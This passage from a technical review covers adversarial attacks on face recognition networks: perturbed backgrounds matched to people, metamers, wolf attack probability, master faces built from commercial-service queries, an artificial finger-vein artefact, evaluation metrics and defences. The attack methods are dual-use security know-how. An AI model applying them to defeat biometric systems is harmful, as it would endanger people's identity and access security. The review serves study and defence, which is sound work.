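Tang and colleagues then attacked a version of FaceNet that was 99.05% accurate on a standard benchmark. They wanted to change the apparent gender of a face while FaceNet still matched it to the original. They used an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds a picture from it, and adjusted the code to minimise

loss for the opposite gender + k × distance between the new and original embeddings

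plus small penalties that kept the picture realistic. The weight k started at zero, so the face could change freely at first, and then rose to pull the embedding back.

They tried this on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. An attempt succeeded if FaceNet still matched the pair as one person and human judges agreed that the result was a face of the other gender. The average success rate with 30 judges was 69.8%. FaceNet's threshold was a distance of 1.242. If this is the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.23, so the test was fairly lenient. The experiment shows that FaceNet can match two faces despite large differences between them, but because all the inputs were altered faces, it doesn't show whether FaceNet would also match a person to an image without a face.

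Retraining had very different effects on the two kinds of attack. The researchers retrained FaceNet on one kind of adversarial picture at a time, then tested it on pictures computed earlier against the original network. After retraining on small perturbations, it got only 11% to 14% of the faces with large changes right. Retraining on faces with large changes raised that accuracy to 55%, and FaceNet also got 98.7% to 99.8% of the pictures with small perturbations right, although it had not trained on any. The small perturbations seem to have depended on the exact weights of the original network, while FaceNet mostly remained insensitive to the same aspects of faces after retraining. An attacker would compute new perturbations against the retrained network, so its high accuracy on the old ones doesn't mean that it was safe.

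### Why a background can involve both

Making a network accept a hedge as a person probably involves both kinds of feature. Suppose people recognise someone when x1 + x2 is at least 2, and a network does so when x1 + x3 is at least 2, where x2 measures how much the picture looks like a face and x3 is a faint pattern that people can't see. A photograph of the person has the values (1, 1, 1), so people and the network both accept it. A hedge has the values (1, -5, 0), so both reject it.

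An attacker who raises x3 from 0 to 1 makes the network accept the hedge, while people still see a hedge. The attacker changes an unnecessary feature, but a small change is enough because the network doesn't use x2. If the network instead required x1 + x2 + x3 to be at least 3, it would still accept the photograph, but the attacker would have to raise x3 to 7. Finding a small perturbation that works therefore doesn't show how much each kind of feature contributes to the problem.

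### Three explanations

Training may never have pushed the network to learn what makes something a face, because the loss only rewards telling people apart. A feature that is the same in nearly every training image, such as having two eyes above a nose, can't help distinguish one person from another. If so, the network may have learned sensible features, such as the spacing of the eyes or the shape of the nose, and it fails because it measures them without checking that the image contains eyes or a nose. Every network trained this way should have the same weakness, although different networks may match the same image of a hedge to different people.

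Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as a function f that gives each image a number, scaled to average zero with a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = -1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

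and robustly useful if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. If the average is 0.5 and an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.8 for every image, the worst-case average is -0.3. The feature is then useful but not robust. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two, since both reduce the loss.

Researchers slightly perturbed each photograph in a training set of small images until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored it under that wrong label. To people, the whole set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It must have learned from the perturbations, so they contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of each class. An equivalent experiment for faces would perturb thousands of pictures of hedges until each matched a chosen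 person, train a new network only on those pictures, and test it on real photographs of the people. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Others disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. In a face network, they might be the corner of an eye or a fold of skin. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some that do not use predictive patterns.

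The matched images may also be artefacts of the search. Zhmoginov and Sandler found that most of the many pictures that share an embedding are noise or fragments of faces. Training determined how the network responds to photographs of people but left its response to most other pictures to chance. An optimiser run to produce a match will find pictures for which the response happens to be high. A network could then process every real face sensibly and still match an altered wall to someone, and that match would reveal little about how the network recognises people.

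### Faces and objects inside the network

A network trained only to identify people distinguishes faces from objects, which counts against the strongest version of the idea that it never learned the difference. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared five networks with the same architecture but different training. They used 96 unaltered images: 32 real faces, 32 objects in which people see a face, and 32 similar objects in which they do not. For each layer, they measured how much the network's responses differed between each pair of images. They then checked how well these differences fitted a pattern in which real faces form one group and all the objects another.

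The network trained only on face identification fitted this pattern best, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with peaks of 0.32 to 0.55 for the other four. It had learned to separate faces from objects without being trained on any objects.

However, it doesn't seem to do this by using facial features. Gupta and Dobs also measured which pixels mattered when each network classified the face-like objects as faces or objects. Scores ranged from 0 for the areas whose pixels mattered least to 1 for those whose pixels mattered most.

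| What the network learned to do | Area | Score for "face" | Score for "object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people | Eyes | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Identify people | Mouth | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Identify people, and detect objects as a single class | Eyes | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Identify people, and detect objects as a single class | Mouth | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Identify people, and sort objects into many classes | Eyes | 0.72 | much lower |
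| Identify people, and sort objects into many classes | Mouth | 0.67 | much lower |

The network trained only on faces relied about equally on these areas for both answers. It may recognise objects simply because they activate few of its features, which would also explain why non-faces gather near one point in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Adding objects to the training data made the network rely more on the face-like parts, even when all the objects came from one class. Face detectors also train on backgrounds, and the patches that fooled one of them came to look like faces.

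So the network contains information about whether a picture shows a face, but a system that only compares a cosine with a threshold may not use it. The separation between groups doesn't guarantee that every object is far from every template. The test used only 64 objects, none of them altered to cause a match.

### Whether the images work on other networks

Adversarial perturbations should often work on other networks if they use patterns that predict identity, because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns. Perturbations that exploit quirks of one network should usually fail on others.

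Different face networks arrange their embeddings of real faces in much the same way, which provides a baseline for comparison with non-face images. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) reports that a linear mapping can largely convert one network's embeddings into another's, and that fitting the mapping takes as few as a hundred faces processed by both networks.

Networks agree much less about perturbed faces. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) describes a test of 10,000 faces altered so that the VGG-Face network would match them to chosen people. A second network, AlexNet, misidentified most of them but matched none to the chosen person. The perturbations evidently damaged something that both networks used, but they produced the chosen identity only in VGG-Face. The two networks have quite different designs, so other pairs might agree more.

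Attacks transfer better between similar networks. *LowKey* (2021), a paper on altering photographs to stop systems from recognising people, found that perturbations worked best on networks with the same type of architecture and training loss as the one they were computed against. Perturbations computed against several networks at once worked nearly as well on each network as those tailored to it. But hiding a face is easier than making it match a particular person.

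Faces reconstructed from embeddings follow a similar pattern. *Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that most earlier methods worked well on the network they were built for and much less well on others, and that its own method narrowed the gap. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that generate a face from an ArcFace embedding. Recognition networks matched between 67% and 100% of the generated faces to the original person.

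This is less impressive than it sounds, because the thresholds were cosines of only about 0.11, and ArcFace was apparently one of the two networks used to evaluate the results, along with AdaFace. But a random embedding would exceed 0.11 only about 1% of the time, so the generated faces clearly captured something about the people. A search restricted to realistic faces finds features that other networks recognise too, which suggests that some of the strangeness of unrestricted results comes from the search and not from the embedding.

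All of these tests used altered or synthesised faces. The evidence on images that do not resemble anything comes from classifiers of digits and objects. Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images on one network and showed them to another with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. Both networks gave many of the images the same label with at least 99.99% confidence, while other images fooled only the first. Separate runs of the evolutionary search also produced similar patterns. At least some fooling images therefore contain features that both networks learned to recognise.

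Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) sort perturbed images into these two types in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starts and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' answers. If the answers hardly changed, they called the image an "adversarial bug", meaning that it exploited a blind spot of one network. Bugs were common among the successful attacks when the allowed change was very small. With larger changes, most images used features that the copies shared.

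Bugs also rarely survived changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept the attacker's chosen label. Among images designed not to transfer to the copies, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to their correct label. These were small photographs of objects, and the classifier had trained with the same kinds of change, but a face recognition system also shifts and rotates each region before it computes the embedding. If face networks behave similarly, a match that appears only when a wall is supplied as a finished crop could easily come from a bug, while a wall that still matches after detection and alignment is more likely to contain features that other networks use.

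### Metamers and inversions

Another approach is to look directly at which inputs a network treats as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this for networks that recognise objects or speech, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural picture or sound. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the activity matched. With no other constraint, the result could differ from the original in any way that had little effect on that activity.

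Researchers made metamers for ten standard object networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People usually succeeded with metamers from early layers, but their answers were close to chance for the last layers. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise, although the network that produced them still recognised them as well as the original photographs. Other networks generally failed to recognise them too. People's success at recognising a metamer closely tracked that of other networks, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

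This supports the idea that the search finds quirks of individual networks. But it also fits Tang and colleagues' account of missing features, because a network that treats noise and a photograph as equal must ignore whatever makes them look different to people.

Adversarial training repeatedly perturbs the training images to cause errors, and the network learns to give the correct answer anyway. Feather and colleagues found that this training made a network's metamers more recognisable to people and to other networks, though still less so than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Requiring the metamers to be smooth helped, but not as much.

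Ilyas and colleagues saw a related difference when they adjusted one photograph to match an unrelated photograph's activity in a late layer. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looked more like the starting photograph, just as an altered hedge would still look like a hedge. When they used an adversarially trained classifier instead, a new network trained on the resulting images could resist some attacks, unlike one trained on images from the ordinary classifier. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that inverting an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, recovers the content of the original picture. Searches from different random starts gave different images, some of them mirrored, with the same content.

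These results suggest that adversarial training removes some of the patterns that people can't see, but a network that resists small perturbations doesn't necessarily represent images the way people do. Across 25 adversarially trained object networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted attacks and how recognisable its metamers were. In another comparison, two networks resisted attacks about equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers. This fits Tang and colleagues' claim that unnecessary features and missing features are separate problems.

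It may not be necessary to change the networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-layer metamers can become recognisable when the search has to match several networks at once. An image that matches all of them can't depend on the quirks of one. If the same were true of face networks, a background altered to match a person on many of them might begin to look like a face, in which case the attack would no longer use a non-face image.

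There seems to be no published study of metamers for a face recognition network, or of inversions from an adversarially trained one. The closest experiment is in *Unrecognizable Yet Identifiable* (2024). Zakharov, Kuznetsov and Frontoni wanted to store face photographs without revealing what people look like, so they trained a network to distort each photograph while keeping its embedding close to the original's. They report changing the image content by more than 70% with no loss of recognition accuracy. The 70% measures the change to the image, not how often people failed to recognise the face, and the distorted pictures only had to work with the network used to make them.

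This fits Zhmoginov and Sandler's finding that more recognisable pictures lay further from the target embedding. In both studies, a picture could have an embedding close to a person's without looking like that person. Neither study determined whether the embeddings were close because of patterns that predict identity in ordinary photographs or because of quirks of the network.

### Which parts of a photograph matter

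A simpler explanation for matches with backgrounds would be that face networks identify people partly by their surroundings. George and colleagues tested this by covering equal areas of the face and the background in pairs of photographs of the same person, and measuring

(drop in similarity with the face covered) - (drop in similarity with the background covered)

The result was positive for ArcFace and AdaFace, so they relied mainly on the face. It was near zero for CLIP and other general image networks. The researchers then used face swaps to put a different person in front of the same background. As they revealed more of the background, the general networks soon matched pictures by background, while the face networks mostly still matched them by person.

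The surroundings still have some influence. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, studied nine face networks with photographs of 1,000 people. For each pair of photographs of the same person, they multiplied a layer's activity at each position by the gradient of the similarity between the two photographs, and kept the positive values. They used a separate network to label each position as nose, hair, background and so on.

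In the first layer, the background accounted for about 7% to 23% of the positive activity, depending on the network. Among the most important 1% of pixels, the share of hair and background was lower and that of the centre of the face was higher, with the nose alone accounting for 19% to 30%. The shares varied greatly between photographs. For one person, the background's share of the most important pixels averaged 5.7% but ranged from 0.3% to 28.2%.

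Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked their maps by covering the most important 1% of pixels, which lowered the cosine similarity by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random positions. This confirms that the maps identify pixels that matter. However, the test didn't measure the background's effect separately, so large background shares don't necessarily mean that the background changes the match.

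Hair can be a misleading clue too, if most of a person's training photographs show the same hairstyle. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) treats hair as a possible source of such correlations between appearance and identity. But networks can tell people apart without seeing hair. In *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022), a face network distinguished identical twins better than people did, using pictures cropped to the inner part of the face.

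Some of what these networks learn also agrees with human judgement. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks with the judgements of 864 people, including on pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree. One network trained to identify faces and another trained to classify objects were among those that matched people's judgements most consistently, so the agreement doesn't have to come from features specific to faces.

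In photographs of people, face networks take most of their evidence from the face, and their errors on backgrounds are unlikely to come mainly from memorised scenery. These studies don't show what the networks respond to when there is no face. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024), a study of altered faces, gives a hint. It mapped the regions that influenced other networks' responses to adversarial faces. For the method that transferred best, these regions covered the whole face, while for two weaker methods they were concentrated on small parts of the face or on the background. To match the same person on many networks, a perturbed wall might likewise have to imitate features across a whole face, which would make it harder to keep it looking like a wall.

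## How the failure is measured

Developers usually describe the security of a face recognition system by its false match rate (FMR). They calculate this rate only from comparisons between faces, so it excludes background crops that match by accident. It also excludes pictures an attacker has altered to match, because the people compared are "zero-effort impostors", who are not trying to pass as anyone else.

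### What the false match rate predicts

Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, give a general formula for how the size of the gallery affects false matches. If comparisons are independent, the chance that a probe matches at least one of N enrolled people is

1 - (1 - FMR)^N

The false match rate (FMR) of widely used commercial systems is reportedly around one in a million. With a gallery of 10,000 people, each probe then has about a 1% chance of falsely matching someone. Suppose a street camera's face detector mistakes patches of wall and foliage for faces 200 times a day. If these crops matched people as often as strangers' faces do, the system would make about two false identifications a day.

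Durbet and colleagues also calculate how many attempts an outsider needs before one of them matches anybody in the gallery. The median is roughly

ln 2 / (N × FMR)

or 69 attempts in this example. The street camera would submit that many background crops in about eight hours, with no attacker involved. Some of their published figures don't agree with this formula. They conclude that a system with an FMR of one in a million offers fewer than 10 bits of security, meaning fewer than 2^10 attempts, once it has more than 10 users. For 10 users the formula gives about 69,000 attempts, or 16 bits. Security falls below 10 bits only at about 700 users.

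The estimate of two false identifications a day assumes that backgrounds match the gallery as often as strangers' faces do. Ordinary background may match less often, since DaliFace rejected it more readily than strangers' faces in the watchlist competition. But a few bad templates could raise the number. If a tenth of the camera's false detections fell in the cluster of unreadable pictures that *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* describes, and the gallery contained one blurred template that matched them all, the system would make 20 false identifications a day.

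The 200 crops may not be independent either. A fixed camera can detect the same patch of wall 200 times a day. If each distinct patch has a 1% chance of matching someone, 99 cameras out of 100 would produce no false identifications and the last would produce 200 a day. The average would still be two per camera per day, although no camera would produce two.

A result on unusual inputs is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gallery. *Coincidental Generation* (2023) describes a test in which a commercial celebrity recogniser was given 1,000 computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist. It identified 144 of them as real people. That would be about 1.6 false matches per million comparisons if the gallery held 100,000 celebrities, but about 156 per million if it held only 1,000. The inputs were synthetic faces, so the result doesn't give a rate for backgrounds, but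 false matches on backgrounds could be counted in the same way.

### Wolf attack probability

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed a measure that depends on the worst input instead of the average one. They call an input a wolf if it matches more than one template. A draft of ISO/IEC 19792, a standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, had used the word only for biometric samples, such as a real finger or face. Une and colleagues extended it to every input the system can receive, including artificial objects, so a picture of a wall can also be a wolf.

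For each input, they take the average chance that it matches a template chosen at random from all people. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the highest value that any input reaches:

WAP = maximum over all possible inputs of (average chance of matching a template)

The FMR takes the average over human inputs instead of the maximum over all inputs. It can't exceed the WAP, but it can be far lower, as in this made-up example with five templates:

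| Input | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face of stranger 1 | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| Face of stranger 2 | no | match | no | no | no | 20% |
| Face of stranger 3 | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| Face of stranger 4 | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| Untouched wall | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| Computed pattern | match | match | no | match | no | 60% |

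One of the 20 comparisons with strangers' faces is a false match, so the FMR is 5%. If these six pictures were the only possible inputs, the WAP would be 60%. Testing a thousand more strangers who match nobody would lower the FMR to about 0.02% but leave the WAP at 60%. Une and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least 1/WAP inputs to match everyone, so at least two in this example.

Nobody can test every possible image on a face network, so any search for wolves (images that match many people's templates) gives only a lower limit for the wolf attack probability (WAP). The WAP also assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm but has no information about the victim's face, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has a chosen person's template. That attacker could alter 1,000 photographs of walls to match 1,000 different people and succeed every time without creating a wolf, because each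 altered photograph might match only one template.

### Wolves for fingerprints and finger veins

Une and colleagues applied their measure to fingerprints and finger veins, not faces. Their fingerprint system compares minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and accepts a print if enough points agree in position and direction. In their example, each template has 40 points, each with 400 possible positions and four possible directions, and at least 25 points have to agree. An earlier estimate gave a random print with 40 points a 2^-80 chance of matching, or about one in 10^24.

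They then calculated the chance for an artificial print with a point at all 400 positions. Such a print matches every position in the template, so the attacker only needs 25 of the 40 directions to agree, each with a one in four chance. This raises the probability of a match to 2^-21, about one in two million. If only 10 points have to agree, the probability is about 57%. No real finger has 400 such points, and the earlier researchers had pointed out that a system could easily reject prints with too many. Doing so checks whether the input looks like a finger, much as a face detector checks for a face.

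The finger-vein result is more extreme. The matching algorithm that Une and colleagues examined labels each point of a reduced image as vein, background or ambiguous. Its mismatch score is the number of points where one image has vein and the other has background, divided by the total number of vein points in both. Ambiguous points never add to the score, so an input that is ambiguous everywhere has a mismatch of zero with every template, and the algorithm accepts it at any threshold. Une and colleagues call such an input a universal wolf. They identified it only for the matching step, and had not found an object that would produce it once the system had processed a camera image.

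*Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack* (Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues, 2016) tested a physical artefact against a finger vein system. The artefact was a pattern printed on transparent film and laid over white plastic and orange rubber plates, which let through about as much infrared light as a finger. Camera noise turned some of the ambiguous points in the pattern into vein or background, so the artefact was no longer a universal wolf, meaning one that matches every finger. It still matched 51.6% of 280 images from 70 real fingers. The system was experimental, and at the threshold used it wrongly accepted 1.6% of impostors and wrongly rejected 1.6% of genuine users.

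A table reproduced in the same paper gives a success rate of 39.2% at a stricter threshold that admitted no impostors. Its other values conflict with the main result of 51.6%, because they show the artefact matching more often than that even though the threshold was stricter. The table probably comes from a different run.

A system can reduce its WAP by using a different threshold for each input. *A Theoretical Framework for Constructing Matching Algorithms Secure against Wolf Attack* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2013) showed that this can lower the WAP almost to the false accept rate if the system knows exactly how each input's scores are distributed. In the made-up example, the computed pattern would have to pass a stricter threshold than the strangers' faces would.

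None of these numbers apply to faces. Cosine similarity has no equivalent of the ambiguous point, because an embedding can't point towards every template at once. If the templates are at right angles to each other, the squares of an embedding's cosines with them add up to at most 1. At the ArcFace threshold of 0.36, each match accounts for at least 0.36² ≈ 0.13 of that sum, so one image can match at most seven people, however many are enrolled. An embedding that points equally towards seven such templates has a cosine of 1/√7 ≈ 0.378 with each. With eight, the cosine falls to 0.354 and none of them match. Real templates are not all at right angles, and an image can match many more people if their templates are close together.

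### Faces that match many people

Researchers have also searched for wolves among pictures of faces, which they call master faces. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) was the first such study. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) ran a larger search in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*. They used StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. An evolutionary search varied the numbers and kept the lists whose faces matched the most people. After finding one master face, they removed everyone it matched and searched for another to match the people who remained.

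The targets were 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of press photographs. The recognition networks were FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. FaceNet and SphereFace used thresholds with a false match rate of about 0.1%, and Dlib used its recommended threshold. In some cases a single face matched more than 20% of the targets, and nine faces together matched 40% to 60%, depending on the network.

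Shmelkin and colleagues also looked for master embeddings without requiring a picture. For Dlib, they found nine points in embedding space that matched about 92% of the people, which shows how crowded that space was. They then trained a network to turn these points into pictures, but Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine pictures, and the best picture matched about 2% of the people. Images near those points may still exist, because the researchers used a network trained on the embeddings of ordinary faces instead of adjusting pixels to reach each point.

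In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues likewise suspected that master faces come from dense regions of embedding space. When they simulated an attacker presenting master faces to a camera, the faces mostly kept their false matches.

The early results did not carry over to newer networks. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published master faces on six more recent networks, including ArcFace and MagFace. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, each face matched an average of only 0.01% to 0.31% of the people in three datasets. Shmelkin's team had reported 17% to 22% for people who were not part of the search. The master faces' scores closely resembled those of ordinary impostors. But Terhörst and colleagues did not search for new master faces on the six networks, so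 such faces may still exist.

In August 2026, Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, reported a search designed for current systems. They assume that the attacker can't see the target system's scores but knows which commercial service it runs on, and can buy access to the same service. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker submits pairs of public face images to the service and converts the returned scores into approximate cosines.
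2. From the cosines, the attacker works out how the embeddings lie relative to each other. Two images with a cosine of 0.6, for example, can go at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The true positions may be a rotated version of these, but rotation doesn't change which embeddings match.
3. The attacker places the embeddings of 93,431 people in this way and looks for a few points that lie close to as many of them as possible.
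4. The attacker generates a face for each point, again guided by scores from the service.

Paik and Hwang tested the faces against people in LFW and in a second collection with 10,572 people. They counted how many targets matched at least one of 5, 10 or 30 faces, since a real system would block someone after a limited number of attempts. As a baseline, they submitted the same number of randomly chosen faces. These are the LFW results for Amazon's face comparison service:

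| FMR at the threshold | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.493% | 1.365% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.920% | 5.218% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% |

The queries cost about $100. Across Amazon's service and an open-source network, ElasticFace, master faces did 1.75 to 9.5 times as well as random faces at the two stricter thresholds. The highest and lowest ratios are based on very few matches. The 9.5 comes from matching 0.076% of the LFW images rather than 0.008%, at most ten images. The 1.75 comes from matching about 1.5 people rather than 0.8 in the second collection. The advantage at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 or 10,000 is better established.

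A small advantage per person matters more in a search of many people. With Amazon's service at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of five faces matches someone in a gallery of 1,000 is about 39% for random faces and 76% for master faces. This assumes that the people in the gallery match independently.

All of these inputs were synthesised faces in digital form, and Paik and Hwang did not attack a working system. Their master faces looked like white men but also matched women and people who were not white. This is relevant to backgrounds because the match depended on the position of the embedding, not on what people see in the picture. The second and third steps of the attack don't depend on what the final image looks like, so an attacker with the network's weights could in principle alter a photograph of a hedge to produce the same embeddings. The maximum over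 all images can't be lower than the maximum over faces, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Success rates, image changes and rejection scores

Researchers usually measure an attack on a chosen person by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the altered image passes the match threshold. This measure needs a threshold set at a known false match rate (FMR). For example, Rozsa and colleagues' 100% success rate against cosine matching is for an FMR of 0.1%.

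Even with a fixed threshold, the rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked several networks in *FaceSec*, assuming in turn that the attacker knew nothing about the network, only its training data, only its architecture, or both. They trained versions of the networks to choose from 100 people, and altered faces so that the system would no longer identify them correctly. Coloured stickers on the cheeks and forehead worked against the largest ArcFace network 4% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew both its training data and its architecture. The reported success rate is 1 minus accuracy, so it also includes any mistakes the system would have made on the unaltered photographs. A test on backgrounds would have to subtract the matches that occur without an attack.

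Studies also need to report how much an attack changes the image. Tong and colleagues allowed one attack to change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. They allowed a sticker attack to change values by the full 255 levels, but only on about 20% of the image, which averages up to about 51 levels per value over the whole image. Success rates for the two attacks are therefore not directly comparable. For backgrounds, it would be more informative to report the smallest change that produces a match and the share of people who see a face in the result.

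Other measures describe how well a system recognises that an image is unlike its training data, but not whether the system would match that image to a person. *Improving Training and Inference of Face Recognition Models via Random Temperature Scaling* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to estimate the uncertainty of each picture. It tested the estimate on unaltered photographs, 349 of dogs and 3,671 of cats, that a face detector had wrongly accepted as human faces. These are close to the non-face images this report covers, although a cat's face resembles a human one in having two eyes above a nose.

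One test sets an uncertainty cut-off that keeps 90% or 95% of real faces, then counts how many animal pictures the system rejects. If it rejected 90% of them, about 400 would remain, and all or none of those could match someone, depending on the gallery and the match threshold. The uncertainty score also doesn't separate non-faces from difficult faces, since the network gave faces in profile high uncertainty as well.

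Tests of presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, mask or other object in front of the sensor, use another set of error rates. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards define one rate for attacks that a check wrongly accepts as genuine and another for genuine users that it wrongly flags as attacks. A separate rate measures how often the whole system accepts an attack as the intended person. The artificial finger's 51.6% is closest to this last rate. These rates don't cover accidental matches, such as those from an ordinary wall, although a pattern printed on a wall could be a presentation attack. The formula that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses for the FMR doesn't cover accidental matches from non-face images either. A laboratory that uses either method would have to report non-face images separately.

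### A direct test on backgrounds

A direct test would measure accidental matches and deliberate ones on the same backgrounds, with faces as controls:

| Input | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Untouched crops from scenes without people | How often ordinary backgrounds match someone |
| Untouched background crops that a detector accepted as faces | How often this happens with the crops that reach the recognition network in practice |
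| The same crops with random noise | Whether any change of a given size produces matches |
| The same crops with a computed change of the same size | How often an attack on a chosen person succeeds |
| Images synthesised from random pixels | Whether it matters that the starting image is a real scene |
| Untouched faces of people who are not enrolled | Whether the threshold gives the intended FMR |
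| The same faces with a computed change | Whether a background is harder to alter than a face |
| New photographs of enrolled people | Whether the system still recognises the right people |

The second group needs dividing further. *Understanding Fake Faces* (2018) separates false detections by older detectors with hand-written features, false detections by neural networks, and objects in which people also see a face, and these three kinds may well have different match rates. Volunteers would have to look at every crop before and after the change to confirm that they see no face in it.

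The experimenters would use a separate set of faces to choose each network's thresholds at several false match rates, from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and then keep those thresholds fixed for all inputs. They would also need two galleries of the same size, perhaps 10,000 people each, one with only clear photographs and one that includes a known number of blurred or blank templates. If backgrounds matched much more often in the second gallery, bad enrolment pictures would be the likely cause.

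The number of backgrounds matters more than the number of comparisons. If none of n independent images matches anyone, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, about 1% of strangers' faces would match someone in a gallery of 10,000. Showing that backgrounds match less often than that would take at least 300 independent backgrounds with no matches. Those 300 images would yield three million comparisons, but comparisons that share an image are not independent, and neither are 300 frames from one camera. Each background should therefore come from a different scene.

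For untouched images, the main result would be the share that match anyone. The next would be the share of templates that the most successful image matches, which gives a lower limit for the WAP. For altered images, the experimenters would pick targets at random and increase the allowed change in steps, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. They would record the smallest change that works and whether the altered image also matches the target on a second network.

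Each test would have to run both with and without the detector. Without it, the recognition network receives a finished crop, so the result describes only the matching step. With it, the system has to find and align the region in the full photograph. Paik and Hwang distinguish the false match rate (FMR), which describes the matcher, from a false acceptance rate that also includes failures elsewhere in the system. For backgrounds, the run without the detector would give the first rate and the run with it would give the second.

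The full run should record the stage at which each attempt fails. Suppose 95% of altered crops match their target when supplied directly, but the detector finds a face in only 20% of the full photographs, and only 10% of those still match after alignment. The attack on the whole system then succeeds 2% of the time. Reporting only the 95% would make the attack look far more dangerous than it is. Readers also need the rate at each stage, because the 2% alone doesn't show that a better attack on the detector might raise overall success to 10%.

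## Defences and how well they hold

Some defences reject most ordinary non-face images, and others make altered photographs of faces less likely to match. There seems to be no published test of any defence on a background that someone had altered to match a person. The tests used these inputs instead:

| Defence | Inputs in the tests |
|---|---|
| Stricter detector and match thresholds | Untouched backgrounds and faces |
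| Uncertainty scores | Untouched pictures of cats and dogs, and faces |
| Comparing the probe with a person's other photographs | Untouched and degraded faces |
| Training on unlabelled faces | Untouched faces |
| Adversarial training | Altered faces |
| Certified bounds | Altered faces |
| Detecting or filtering out perturbations | Altered faces |

An attacker who knows about a defence can often account for it when calculating how to alter the picture, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Most of the tests on altered faces didn't include adaptive attacks, so they probably overstate how well the defences work.

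### Stricter thresholds

An operator can raise the detector threshold or the match threshold, but both changes also reject real faces. The watchlist competition showed this for detectors, and raising the match threshold has a similar effect. When Kasım and colleagues allowed one false identification per image, the entry that combined RetinaFace with AdaFace correctly named 92% of the enrolled people's faces. That share fell to 74% at one per 10 images, 32% at one per 100 and 11% at one per 1,000. The false identifications include strangers' faces as well as unaltered background.

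Higher thresholds do less to stop a deliberate attack. The universal patches that came to look like faces passed a detector threshold of 0.99, and the LOTS algorithm matched altered faces to chosen people in every attempt at a cosine threshold of 0.85. An attacker can run the optimiser for longer to reach a higher score, while the higher threshold can reject enrolled people whose faces are blurred in the picture.

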